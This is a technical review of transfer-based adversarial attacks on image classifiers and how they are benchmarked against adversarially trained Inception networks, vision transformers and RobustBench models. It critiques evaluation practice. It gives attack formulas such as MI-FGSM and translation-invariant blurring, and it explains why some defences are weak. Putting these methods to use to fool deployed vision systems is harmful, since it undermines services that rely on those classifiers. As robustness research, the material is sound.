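# Adversarially trained networks and vision transformers as test cases for adversarial attacks

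## How an attack is tested on a model the attacker has not seen

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label such as "tabby cat" or "school bus". An adversarial example is a picture altered slightly, within a set limit, so that the classifier mislabels it. An adversarial attack is the procedure that computes the alteration. Researchers have proposed more than a hundred attacks on classifiers the attacker has no access to, and they usually support a new one with a table of success rates. Besides ordinary networks, the table tends to include two groups that are harder to fool: robust models, which are trained to resist adversarial examples, and vision transformers, a newer network design. Researchers often present a high success rate on these models as evidence that the attack would work in the real world.

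### The attacker's problem

Anyone can change a classifier's answer by painting over the picture, so the limit on the alteration matters. A digital image stores each colour value of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. The attacker may move each value up or down by at most a perturbation budget, ε, which papers write as a fraction of that scale. A budget of 16/255 allows sixteen steps in either direction. All the pictures within the budget of an original picture x make up the ε-ball around x:

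B(x) = { x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i }

Because the limit applies to each value separately, this "ball" is a box centred on x. Some papers limit the overall (Euclidean) distance instead, but the tests described here usually limit each value.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why such small changes can matter, starting with a linear model that multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size m and the attacker shifts every input by ε in whichever direction raises the sum, the output rises by ε·m·n. The total change therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though each input changes only slightly. A colour picture of 224×224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. The paper argues that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen to them.

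Attackers differ in what they know about the victim model, the one they want to fool. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute its gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change in each pixel. In a query attack, the attacker can only send pictures to the model and use the scores or labels it returns to adjust the next picture. In a transfer attack, the attacker can do neither, and instead computes the adversarial example on another network, the surrogate model, and sends the finished picture to the victim model. This division follows *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), a report on a contest that Google Brain organised for the NIPS 2017 machine learning conference. Transfer attacks are possible because a picture that fools one network often fools another, although the share given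 in the report ranges from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models and the data.

Whatever the attacker knows, the computation has the same form. Let f be the classifier, y the true label, and L the loss, a number that is high when f gives the true label a low probability. The attacker looks for the picture in the box with the highest loss:

maximise L(f(x′), y) over all x′ in B(x)

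This is the untargeted version, in which any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker instead minimises the loss for a chosen wrong label. In a transfer attack, f is the surrogate model, and the formula does not include the victim model. The attacker solves the problem for the surrogate and hopes that the solution also works on the victim.

### One step, many steps, and momentum

The simplest way to attack the problem is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and his co-authors derived from the linear picture. It takes the gradient of the loss once and moves every colour value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

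x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

FGSM would find the exact maximum of the loss inside the box if the loss were linear there. For a deep network the result is an approximation, which gets worse as the box gets bigger. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found that FGSM pushed the error of a network on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, to between 63% and 69%, whether the budget was 2/255 or 32/255.

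The iterated version, I-FGSM, takes T smaller steps of size α, often α = ε/T, and computes a fresh gradient at each:

x₀ = x, xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)) )

Clip moves any value that has left the box back to its edge. I-FGSM is far stronger than FGSM against the network that supplies the gradients, but it can be weaker against other networks, which is the central difficulty of transfer attacks. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio trained two copies of Inception v3, a convolutional network from Google, that differed only in their random starting values and the order of the training examples. Of the FGSM pictures that fooled the first copy, 56% also fooled the second, compared with 46% for I-FGSM. An iterated variant that steers towards the label the network considers least likely fooled the network that supplied its gradients more than 99% of the time, but only 13% of the pictures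 that fooled the first copy also fooled the second.

The two copies had the same architecture and training data, so architecture cannot explain the loss of transfer. The 2016 paper tentatively suggests that iterated attacks overfit to the parameters of one network. A model overfits when it learns accidental features of its training data, and here the surrogate model is the equivalent of that data. Each additional step can move the image further into a region of high loss that exists only in the surrogate.

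Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, proposed a remedy that later work has adopted almost as a default. Their method, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total g of past gradients and steps in the direction of the total:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y) / ‖∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁) )

Raw gradients vary a good deal in size from step to step, so dividing each one by the sum of its absolute values puts the steps on a common scale. The decay factor μ sets how much weight past gradients keep. With μ = 0 the method is the same as I-FGSM, and with μ = 1 it adds up all the scaled gradients so far. Dong and his co-authors tried values from 0 to 2 and found that transfer peaked at around 1.

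Their main experiment used Inception v3 as the surrogate model, a budget of 16/255 and 1,000 pictures that all the tested networks classified correctly. FGSM fooled the surrogate 72.3% of the time, and I-FGSM and MI-FGSM both fooled it 100% of the time. On Inception v4, a related network not used to compute the attacks, the success rates were 28.2% for FGSM, 22.8% for I-FGSM and 48.8% for MI-FGSM. As the number of steps rose from one to ten, I-FGSM's success rate on other networks gradually fell, while MI-FGSM's held steady.

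Momentum helps, but the reason is less certain. Dong and colleagues found that the directions of successive steps were more consistent under MI-FGSM, which fits the idea that momentum moves the image past local maxima of the loss that are specific to one network. They also mention that consistent steps produce a larger overall perturbation, which could also explain the improvement. With ten steps of ε/10, a colour value changes by the full ε only if all ten steps go in the same direction. I-FGSM often reverses direction, so it uses less of the allowed change. The experiment does not separate the two explanations.

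Many newer attacks follow this procedure but change how they obtain the gradient. Some average it over shuffled, resized or rotated copies of the image, some combine several surrogate models, and others retrain the surrogate model first.

### Robust models and vision transformers

Adversarial training, the most common way to make a robust model, builds the attacker's problem into the training of the network. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a minimum over a maximum. With θ for the network's parameters, δ for the perturbation and E for the average over the data, the developer solves:

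min over θ of E [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem described above, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the altered pictures. In practice, the developer attacks each picture in a batch using the network's current parameters, adjusts the parameters so that the network classifies the altered pictures correctly, and repeats this with fresh attacks throughout training. For the inner step, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), essentially I-FGSM from a random starting point in the box. If the loss is low at the true inner maximum, no perturbation within the budget can fool the network.

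No one can compute the true maximum for a deep network, so training uses an attack to approximate it, and the protection is only as good as that attack. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio trained an Inception v3 on one-step attacks. At a budget of 16/255, it correctly classified 73.9% of one-step adversarial examples but only 1.5% of those from the iterated least-likely-label attack. Training on PGD gives better but imperfect protection. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the best network of Mądry and his co-authors was 46% accurate under their strongest white-box attack and 64% accurate under transfer attacks. The gap shows that when a transferred picture fails to fool a network, another picture within the same budget may still succeed.

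Vision transformers (ViTs), most of which have had no training against attacks, are hard to attack for a different reason. They are built rather differently from convolutional networks, so an attacker who uses a convolutional surrogate model computes gradients on a function unlike the target. A convolutional network, the older design, slides small filters across the picture, so its early layers combine only neighbouring pixels. A ViT first cuts the picture into square patches. In a common version, a picture of 224×224 pixels yields 196 patches of 16×16 pixels. The network converts the 768 colour values of each patch into a list of numbers, called a token, and adds a code for the patch's position. It then passes the tokens through a stack of attention layers. Each layer computes a weight for every pair of tokens and updates each token with the resulting weighted mixture, so a patch in one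 corner can influence a patch in the opposite corner from the first layer onwards. Finally, the network turns a summary of the tokens into a score for each label.

### One run of the usual test

Protocols vary, but *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical one to test a large share of the published transfer attacks under the same settings.

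The test starts from the ImageNet-compatible dataset, 1,000 pictures that the organisers of the NIPS 2017 contest released for development. The organisers say they collected pictures that had never appeared in a public dataset, labelled them with an existing ImageNet classifier, and checked the labels by hand. This procedure probably favours pictures that classifiers of that time already recognised. Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, instead describe the pictures as images from the 2012 ImageNet competition data.

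The experimenter resizes the pictures to 224×224 pixels and loads the surrogate model, normally ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network with standard training. For each picture, the attack under test takes ten steps of 1.6/255 within a budget of 16/255. The result is 1,000 altered pictures, which stay the same from then on. The experimenter feeds them to one victim model after another and records an attack success rate (ASR) for each:

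ASR = (altered pictures with f(x′) ≠ y) / (all altered pictures)

Here f is the victim model, and the attack succeeds if f gives any label other than the true one, though other papers count success differently. The table has one column for each victim model. Wang and colleagues use four convolutional networks, one of which is the surrogate model itself, then four transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin) and five defences. One defence is an adversarially trained network. Another, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of the picture and returns the most common label. The other three, HGD, NRP and DiffPure, try to clean the picture before a classifier receives it.

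The following extract from their results, in percent, covers the three attacks described above and two stronger ones, BSR and MEF. BSR shuffles and rotates blocks of the picture before each gradient computation, and MEF searches for regions where the loss is both high and flat.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
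| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 | 40.0 | 15.8 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 | 39.7 | 8.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 | 40.6 | 13.3 |
| BSR | 99.0 | 96.8 | 90.8 | 54.3 | 84.7 | 44.8 | 32.4 |
| MEF | 99.3 | 95.3 | 91.4 | 68.4 | 88.3 | 47.6 | 44.3 |

The I-FGSM row shows the overfitting, with a success rate of 99.6% on the surrogate model and 17.7% on Inception-v3. The two modern attacks have largely overcome this problem on other convolutional networks, but they still fail on a large share of the pictures against ViT and models defended by DiffPure.

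### The case for hard victims

The most practical reason to test on adversarially trained networks and vision transformers is that strong attacks already succeed almost every time on easier models. In the experiments of Liang and colleagues, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate model, the six strongest of eight attacks all scored between 99.7% and 99.9% on DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, so those results hardly distinguish them. On ConViT, a transformer, the same six attacks ranged from 39.0% to 58.5%. The paper's best attack leads the best earlier one by 3.3 points on average over eight victim models, and about 3.2 of those points come from the four transformers.

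In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) point out that an engineer building a vision service can choose among many architectures, and that the attacker does not know which one is running. The attacker therefore needs images that work on all the plausible choices, so their benchmark tests attacks on five convolutional networks, four transformers and an MLP-Mixer, which is a third type of network. However, the benchmark assumes that the attacker knows what data the victim model was trained on.

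An attack that beats another on ordinary networks can do worse than it on defended ones. In the tables of Wang and colleagues, the DIM attack, which resizes and pads the picture at random, beats TIM, which smooths the gradient, on every standard model. DIM scores 71.0% to TIM's 57.9% on VGG-16, and 27.5% to 15.3% on ViT. When DiffPure defends the model, TIM does better, with 32.3% to DIM's 19.9%. Someone who expects a defence of this kind would therefore choose the wrong attack if they relied on the results for undefended models.

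Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) argue in *RobustBlack* that researchers have mostly tested transfer and query attacks on weak defences, and that the conclusions do not hold against stronger ones. They take their victim models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The success rate of LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks in their comparison, fell from 87.39% on a standard model to 2.17% on a robust model from 2020. Since companies may well defend the systems they deploy, Djilani and colleagues consider success against undefended networks a poor guide to real danger.

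Public robust models also make it easier to judge a new attack. Kurakin and colleagues write in the contest report that when a researcher announces an attack, outsiders find it hard to tell whether the attack is strong or the researcher implemented the defence badly. Testing the attack on a downloadable network that someone else trained removes some of that doubt.

The attacker does not know the victim model, which may have an unfamiliar architecture or a defence. One can reasonably argue that robust models and transformers are the hardest publicly available models to fool, that an attack that fools them should also fool most deployed models, and that its success rate on them is therefore the fairest available estimate of the threat.

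The argument rests on at least two assumptions. The first is that difficulty is roughly a single scale, so that success on a hard victim model implies success on an easier one. The reversal between DIM and TIM already casts some doubt on this. The second is that the number in the column measures the attack. This looks plausible for ViT, where the success rates of all the gradient-based attacks that Wang and colleagues tested range from 7.5% to 68.4%. On the adversarially trained network, the same attacks all fall between 39.7% and 49.7%. LGV scores 44.6% there, compared with 2.17% in the RobustBlack test, but with four times the budget and a different definition of success. I-FGSM, the weakest attack in the extract above, has a higher success rate against the adversarially trained network (39.7%) than against the undefended VGG-16 (36.5%). Part of the reason may be that the success rate also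 counts pictures that the network would have misclassified without any attack.

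## The adversarially trained Inception networks of 2017 as test cases

Tables of transfer attacks often include results for four models: Inc-v3adv, Inc-v3ens3, Inc-v3ens4 and IncRes-v2ens. Each is a single network that researchers at Google and their collaborators trained on ImageNet in 2016 and 2017 and made public. The first three use the Inception v3 design, and the fourth uses Inception ResNet v2, a larger relative. Papers usually group them as "adversarially trained" or "defended" models, but their developers did not train them on PGD, the multi-step attack that Mądry and his co-authors used. A high success rate on these networks therefore does not show that an attack defeats adversarial training in general.

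### One-step training and its defect

Inc-v3adv comes from the 2016 experiments of Kurakin and colleagues. For each training step, they replaced 16 of the 32 pictures in a batch with adversarial versions. They used a one-step attack called Step-LL, which moves every colour value by the full budget towards the label that the network considers least likely, y_LL:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y_LL))

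They preferred Step-LL to FGSM because FGSM uses the true label and leaves a trace of it in the perturbation. A network trained on FGSM learned to recognise that trace and became more accurate on attacked pictures than on clean ones. They also drew a new perturbation budget of up to 16/255 for each picture, because a network trained with one fixed budget became robust only to that budget.

The training reduced accuracy on clean pictures only slightly, from 78.4% to 77.6%. Against one-step attacks, the trained network had the 73.9% accuracy mentioned earlier, compared with 29.5% for the standard network. The training did almost nothing against iterated attacks. Under I-FGSM with the same budget, the trained network classified 23.2% of the pictures correctly, slightly fewer than the standard network's 25.9%. Kurakin and his co-authors also tried training on iterated attacks, but this took a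 lot of computation and brought no robustness. They took some comfort in the poor transfer of iterated attacks, because an attacker without access to the network would have to rely on one-step attacks, which the network seemed able to withstand.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed that this reasoning was wrong. Training on a one-step attack minimises the average loss on the pictures that the attack produces:

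min over θ of E [ L(f(x′; θ), y) ], where x′ is the result of one step on f itself

The loss can fall because the network becomes robust, so that no picture in the box has a high loss. It can also fall because the network's gradients change so that the single step lands on a harmless picture, while harmful ones remain elsewhere in the box. The attack takes its direction from the same network that the training adjusts, so nothing in the formula favours robustness over this second outcome, which is a case of gradient masking. Kurakin and colleagues describe gradient masking in the contest report as breaking the attacker's optimiser without substantially moving the boundaries between classes.

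To find out which had happened, Tramèr and colleagues ran Step-LL with a budget of 16/256 on 10,000 test images. Inc-v3adv misclassified 26.6% of the images when they computed the attack on Inc-v3adv itself, and 36.3% when they transferred it from Inception v4, a standard network. An attacker with full knowledge of a network should do at least as well as one who has never seen it, so the network's own gradient must be misleading. On the standard Inception v3, the white-box attack caused 69.6% error, while the transferred attack caused 43.8%. Perturbations from Inc-v3adv were also weak against other networks, causing 31.1% error on Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for perturbations from the standard Inception v3.

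Two further measurements support this explanation. The first is the cosine similarity between the one-step and the multi-step perturbation, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It averaged 0.13 on the standard Inception v3 and 0.02 on Inc-v3adv, so a single gradient on Inc-v3adv carries almost no information about where a longer search would end. The gradient's average size was 0.17 on Inc-v3adv and 0.10 on the standard network, so it had not vanished. For the second measurement, Tramèr and his co-authors used half of the perturbation budget on a step in a random direction, then computed the gradient and used the other half to step along it. The error on Inc-v3adv rose from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two steps along the gradient gave only 58.3%, so a random first step worked better than one that followed the network's own gradient.

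### Ensemble adversarial training

The remedy is to take some of the perturbations from networks that the training cannot change. Ensemble adversarial training works as follows:

1. The developer collects a few networks with standard training and freezes them.
2. For each batch, the developer picks a source at random, which is either the network in training or one of the frozen networks.
3. The developer computes Step-LL perturbations on that source and replaces half of the batch with the altered pictures.
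4. The network in training learns from the mixed batch, and the procedure returns to step 2.

The network in training cannot affect the gradients of the frozen networks, so it cannot weaken their attacks and has to learn to classify the pictures correctly. The number in a name counts the sources of perturbations, including the network in training. Inc-v3ens3 learned from its own perturbations and those of a standard Inception v3 and a 50-layer ResNet, while Inc-v3ens4 also had a standard Inception ResNet v2 as a source. IncRes-v2ens learned from its own perturbations and those of a standard Inception v3 and a standard Inception ResNet v2. Each finished model is a single network. Liang and colleagues wrongly describe the three as ensembles of three or four networks, which would be a different defence.

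The table gives the error rates, in percent, that Tramèr and colleagues measured with a budget of 16/256. The last column shows the highest error over 20 transfer attacks. These attacks used five methods, each computed on each of three networks not used in the training and on the three combined.

| Network | Clean error | Step-LL on its own gradients | Strongest transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
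| Inception v3 (standard) | 22.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 |
| Inc-v3adv | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
| Inc-v3ens3 | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
| Inc-v3ens4 | 24.2 | 43.3 | 33.4 |
| Inception ResNet v2 (standard) | 19.6 | 50.7 | 44.4 |
| IncRes-v2ens | 20.2 | 26.0 | 27.0 |

This was a clear success against the transfer attacks of the time. The strongest of them raised the error of IncRes-v2ens by less than seven points above its clean error. But the strongest attacks tested were FGSM attacks, and none used momentum, which Dong and colleagues introduced later that year.

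The paper also offers a theorem on attacks that do not exist yet. Informally, a network that resists the frozen attackers it trained on will have bounded error against a future attacker, provided that this attacker is not "much stronger", on average, than they were. The formal version considers the average loss on the training attacks and the expected loss under the new attack, A*. With high probability, for every classifier in the family:

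|loss on training attacks − loss under A*| ≤ disc + terms that depend on the size of the training set

The discrepancy, disc, compares how often two classifiers give the same label under a training attack with how often they do so under A*. It is the largest difference between these two frequencies over all pairs of classifiers, averaged over the training attacks. It is small if classifiers that do well against the training attacks also tend to do well against A*.

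No one can calculate the discrepancy for an attack that doesn't exist yet. Deep networks are so flexible that some pair of classifiers will probably produce a large difference, which would make the bound too loose to be useful. Tramèr and his co-authors acknowledge that strong formal guarantees seem out of reach for ImageNet and rely on experiments instead. The theorem is still useful for predicting when the defence should fail, which is when much stronger transfer attacks appear.

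Multi-step white-box attacks were already much stronger. Tramèr and his co-authors state that ensemble adversarial training does not resist them. They give no figures, but say the error rates are similar to those of Inc-v3adv, which had almost no accuracy under the iterated least-likely-label attack. They thought this mattered less for their purpose, because they wanted protection from attackers without access to the network, and iterated attacks rarely transferred. Their training reduced gradient masking. On Inc-v3adv, the one-step attack reached only 7% of the loss that an iterated attack found, compared with 13% on Inc-v3ens3, 18% on Inc-v3ens4 and 19% on the standard Inception v3. The ensemble-trained networks therefore have fairly informative gradients, and an attacker who can compute those gradients finds adversarial examples easily.

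### The contest that made them standard

The NIPS 2017 contest turned these networks into a common test. Teams submitted attacks and defences as programs, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence on 5,000 secret pictures. For each batch of 100 pictures, they drew a budget of 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 or 16/255. Attackers could not query the defences. The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences.

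The organisers included IncRes-v2ens as a baseline defence. In the first development round it came first among 70 submissions, with 95.3% accuracy over all attacks and 97.9% on the clean pictures, which the organisers had chosen to be easy. Tramèr and colleagues then released the network, so attackers could compute gradients on it, and most of the top defence teams built their entries around it. In the final round it came 56th, with an average accuracy of 77.3% and only 1.9% against the most effective attack. According to Kurakin and colleagues, even the winning defence, which averaged 95.3%, fell to 11.8% against the attack that worked best on it. The highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, came from a team that randomly altered each picture before passing it to IncRes-v2ens.

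MI-FGSM won both attack tracks. For the untargeted track, its developers computed the attack on a weighted average of the outputs of eight surrogate models: four standard networks, plus Inc-v3adv, Inc-v3ens3, Inc-v3ens4 and IncRes-v2ens. The rules allowed this, and it was sensible because so many opponents had built on IncRes-v2ens. However, the attack's results on these four adversarially trained networks were therefore white-box, and its results on defences wrapped around one of them were only partly black-box.

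In the MI-FGSM paper, the attack fooled Inc-v3ens3 on 15.1% of the pictures, Inc-v3ens4 on 15.2% and IncRes-v2ens on 7.8% when the standard Inception v3 was the only surrogate. These figures rose to 37.6%, 40.3% and 23.3% when Dong and colleagues attacked six networks at once and held out the seventh as the victim. The six surrogates included the other two ensemble-trained networks. The success rate against these six was above 99%.

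Dong and his co-authors called the three ensemble-trained networks the most robust ImageNet models they knew of. Later researchers could download the networks, the 1,000 development images and the winning attack, and easily compare a new method with published results.

### Two attacks on the contest defences

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, tried to reduce the overfitting of iterated attacks. At each step, with a fixed probability, their method DI-FGSM enlarges the picture to a random size and pads it with zeros before computing the gradient. Perturbations that depend on the exact position of a few pixels no longer help the attack, so it tends to find patterns that still work when the picture changes slightly. Later papers call the combination of this method with momentum DIM.

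Using the eight surrogates of the winning contest entry, DIM averaged a success rate of 73.0% on six victims, compared with 66.4% for MI-FGSM. But three of the victims, Inc-v3adv, IncRes-v2ens and the standard Inception v3, were also surrogates, and DIM fooled them 92% to 98% of the time. Its success rates on the other three, the top defences of the contest, were 20.0%, 69.8% and 64.4%, an average of 51.4%. The 69.8% was for the runner-up, which applies random resizing and padding before IncRes-v2ens, so it contained a surrogate and used the same kind of transformation as the attack.

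The mixed average exaggerates how well the attack transfers and hides most of the improvement over MI-FGSM. On the three contest defences, DIM beat MI-FGSM's average of 35.7% by almost 16 points. On the three surrogates, DIM did between two and three points worse. The abstract reports the combined difference of 6.6 points.

Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, ran a cleaner test. They had noticed that defended networks base their decisions on different regions of a picture than standard networks do, and suspected that perturbations from a standard network were tied too closely to its own regions. They therefore looked for a perturbation that also works when the picture moves a few pixels in any direction:

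maximise Σ wᵢⱼ · L(f(Tᵢⱼ(x′)), y) over all x′ in B(x)

Here Tᵢⱼ shifts the picture by i pixels one way and j pixels the other, and wᵢⱼ is a weight that is lower for larger shifts. Shifts of up to seven pixels in each direction give 15 × 15 = 225 versions of the picture, each with its own gradient. The method avoids this cost by assuming that the network has almost the same gradient at a slightly shifted picture as at the original. The attacker can then compute one gradient, shift it 225 ways and average the results, which is the same as blurring it with a 15×15 table of weights, W:

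xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign( W ∗ ∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y) ) )

The symbol ∗ stands for convolution, the operation that applies the blur. The paper supports the assumption by showing that the loss hardly changes when the picture moves by up to ten pixels. This is weaker evidence than showing that the gradient hardly changes, but the results suggest that the approximation is good enough.

Together with DIM, the translation-invariant attack fooled eight defences 82% of the time on average, at a perturbation budget of 16/255. DIM alone averaged 61.9%. Dong and colleagues used only four surrogates, all with standard training, so the attack did transfer from undefended models to defended ones. The combined attack succeeded 84.8% of the time on Inc-v3ens3, 82.7% on Inc-v3ens4 and 78.0% on IncRes-v2ens. Clean errors can explain little of the 78.0%, since IncRes-v2ens misclassified only 2.1% of the development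 images without an attack. However, the eight defences overlap, since three are the ensemble-trained networks and a fourth, the contest runner-up, contains one of them.

The theorem excluded this situation. Inc-v3ens3 had trained on perturbations from a standard Inception v3, and FGSM on that same design fooled it only 15.6% of the time in the 2019 tests. The translation-invariant version of DIM fooled it 46.9% of the time with the same surrogate and the same attacker knowledge, so the increase came from the improved method alone.

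### Defences that clean or blur the input

The remaining columns in such tables often show results for defences that process the image before classifying it, or classify it many times, without changing how the classifier is trained.

- HGD, the winner of the contest's defence track, uses a second network to estimate the perturbation and subtract it, after training that second network to make the classifier's internal response to the cleaned picture match its response to the original.
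- Randomised smoothing, with its majority vote over noisy copies, makes it possible to prove that the answer is stable within a small Euclidean distance.
- NRP passes the picture through a network trained to remove perturbations that distort a classifier's internal features.
- DiffPure adds enough noise to drown out much of the perturbation and then restores the picture with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step.

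Kurakin and colleagues warn in their contest report that preprocessing defences can work well against transfer attacks but fail when the attacker knows about them and can compute gradients. Even without such knowledge, the type of perturbation matters a great deal. HGD learned from FGSM and I-FGSM perturbations of 20,000 pictures. In the 2019 experiments, FGSM from a standard Inception v3 fooled HGD 2.1% of the time, and the blurred version fooled it 18.4% of the time. FGSM perturbations look grainy and the blurred ones look smooth, so HGD may have failed more often on the blurred ones because its training data lacked smooth perturbations. Something similar might explain why the translation-invariant attack, which later papers call TIM, beat DIM against DiffPure in the benchmark of Wang and colleagues. If so, success against a cleaning defence depends partly on how smooth the perturbation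 is, and adding a blur can raise an attack's success rate.

### The same columns in 2025 and 2026

Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *TESSER*, propose an attack that uses vision transformers as surrogates. It adjusts each token's gradient according to the token's estimated importance and blurs the image slightly at every step. They report an average success rate of 53.55% on three "adversarially trained" convolutional networks and present this as evidence that the attack works against strong defences, an ability they call essential for real-world attacks.

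*TESSER* does not make clear exactly which networks it attacked. Its description of the experiments lists Inc-v3-ens3, Inc-v4-ens4 and IncRes-v2-adv, while its table of results has Inc-v3ens3, Inc-v3ens4 and IncRes-v2adv. Tramèr and his co-authors did not train an ensemble version of Inception v4, so "Inc-v4-ens4" is probably a slip. The third name is harder to resolve, because an adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2 without the ensemble does exist. It is weaker than IncRes-v2ens. The strongest transfer attack in the 2017 tests caused 34.5% error on it, compared with 27.0% on IncRes-v2ens. Either the label is wrong and the network was IncRes-v2ens, or the column does not match the IncRes-v2ens column in other papers. For all three networks, *TESSER* cites Mądry and his co-authors and another paper on adversarial training, but not Tramèr's. Anyone who follows the references would expect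 networks trained on multi-step attacks, which are much harder to fool.

The success rate itself is less striking beside older results. In 2019, DIM combined with the translation-invariant attack averaged 53.7% on Inc-v3ens3, Inc-v3ens4 and IncRes-v2ens, with a single standard ResNet as the surrogate. The comparison is rough because the two papers used different images and a convolutional surrogate is closer to these victim models than a transformer is. But Guesmi and Shafique do not include the 2019 attack among their baselines, so we cannot tell from their tables whether it would have done as well with a transformer as the surrogate.

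In *TESSER*'s experiments, strengthening the blur from 0.5 to 0.8 with ViT-B/16 as the surrogate raised the success rate on the adversarially trained networks from 46.6% to 52.3% and lowered it on other transformers from 83.2% to 81.2%. With Visformer-S as the surrogate, the rate on the adversarially trained networks rose from 47.0% to 61.5%. These results suggest that *TESSER*, like the translation-invariant attack, gains a good deal on these networks by making the perturbation smoother. This fits their training, which included only one-step perturbations, a kind that tends to be grainy.

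Researchers were still testing on these networks in 2026. Liang and his co-authors test on the three ensemble-trained networks and justify the choice by the networks' wide use in earlier work. *IDATA* (2026), an attack that uses a diffusion model, tests on all four networks from 2016 and 2017, together with NRP, DiffPure and two other defences that clean the image. The benchmark of Wang and colleagues, also from 2026, has one column for adversarial training, while older papers have three or four.

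There are reasons to keep the old columns. They allow comparison with almost a decade of earlier results, and they still show differences between attacks. In the *TESSER* experiments, success rates on the three networks ranged from 8.2% to 64.6%, depending on the attack and the surrogate. The networks are also harder to fool than standard networks of the same design. Researchers can use them to compare transfer attacks on this kind of victim, as long as none of the victims served as a surrogate.

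A high score against these networks is weak evidence that an attack endangers a well-defended system. A multi-step white-box attack with a budget of 16/255 reduces their accuracy to almost zero, so nearly every image has adversarial examples within that budget, and a transfer attack only has to find one. In 2019, attacks from standard surrogates already did so about four times out of five. A high score today shows that an attack can beat a partial defence that earlier attacks also beat, but it is little evidence of how the attack would do against networks trained on multi-step attacks. A low score is more informative, because an attack that does worse on these networks than the 2019 methods did from the same surrogates can hardly be called a strong transfer attack.

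## Networks trained on multi-step attacks as test cases

Networks trained on multi-step attacks are a much harder test than the Inception networks of 2017. In the largest published comparison on such networks, which used a perturbation budget of 4/255 and standard surrogate models, every pure transfer attack fooled a robust ResNet-50 on fewer than 3% of the images, while white-box attacks on the same network succeeded on more than 40%. Because of this gap, a low success rate on these networks supports only limited conclusions, as does a high success rate on the weaker 2017 networks.

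### What the extra steps change

Standard training computes one gradient for each update of the network's parameters. One-step adversarial training computes a second gradient to alter the pictures, and training on PGD with K steps computes K extra gradients. Ten-step training therefore takes about eleven times as much computation as standard training. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) calls adversarial training notoriously resource-intensive and notes that most studies of how to do it well used small datasets such as CIFAR-10. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) still described adversarial training of newer architectures on ImageNet as unexplored.

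The extra steps make gradient masking harder because PGD computes a new gradient after each one. The network's gradients would have to be misleading along the whole path and from any starting point, not just at the original picture. Removing the adversarial examples is then probably easier than hiding them. Inc-v3adv, by contrast, lost most of its protection when Tramèr and colleagues added one random step before the gradient step.

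Multi-step training also reduces accuracy more than one-step training does. On clean ImageNet images, a standard ResNet-50 has an accuracy of 76.52%, compared with 64.02% for a robust ResNet-50 that Salman and colleagues released in 2020. One-step training reduced the accuracy of Inc-v3adv by less than one percentage point.

### How RobustBench ranks robust models

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain *RobustBench* because, after more than 3,000 papers on adversarial robustness, it is often unclear which defences work. Their ImageNet ranking uses 5,000 pictures and a budget of 4/255. It orders the models by robust accuracy:

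robust accuracy = share of pictures for which f(x′) = y for every x′ in B(x)

Nobody can check every picture in the box, so Croce and his co-authors estimate this share with AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. Another is the Square attack, which uses only the model's output scores. A picture counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly and all four attacks fail on it.

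The RobustBench tutorial shows how this works with 50 CIFAR-10 pictures, a budget of 8/255 and only the two PGD versions. The example network classifies 46 of the 50 pictures correctly. The first attack fools it on 19, which leaves 27. The second attack uses a different loss and fools it on one more, so the estimated robust accuracy is 26 out of 50, or 52%. Ordinary PGD gives 58% on the same pictures. An additional attack can lower the estimate but not raise it, so the published figure is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy.

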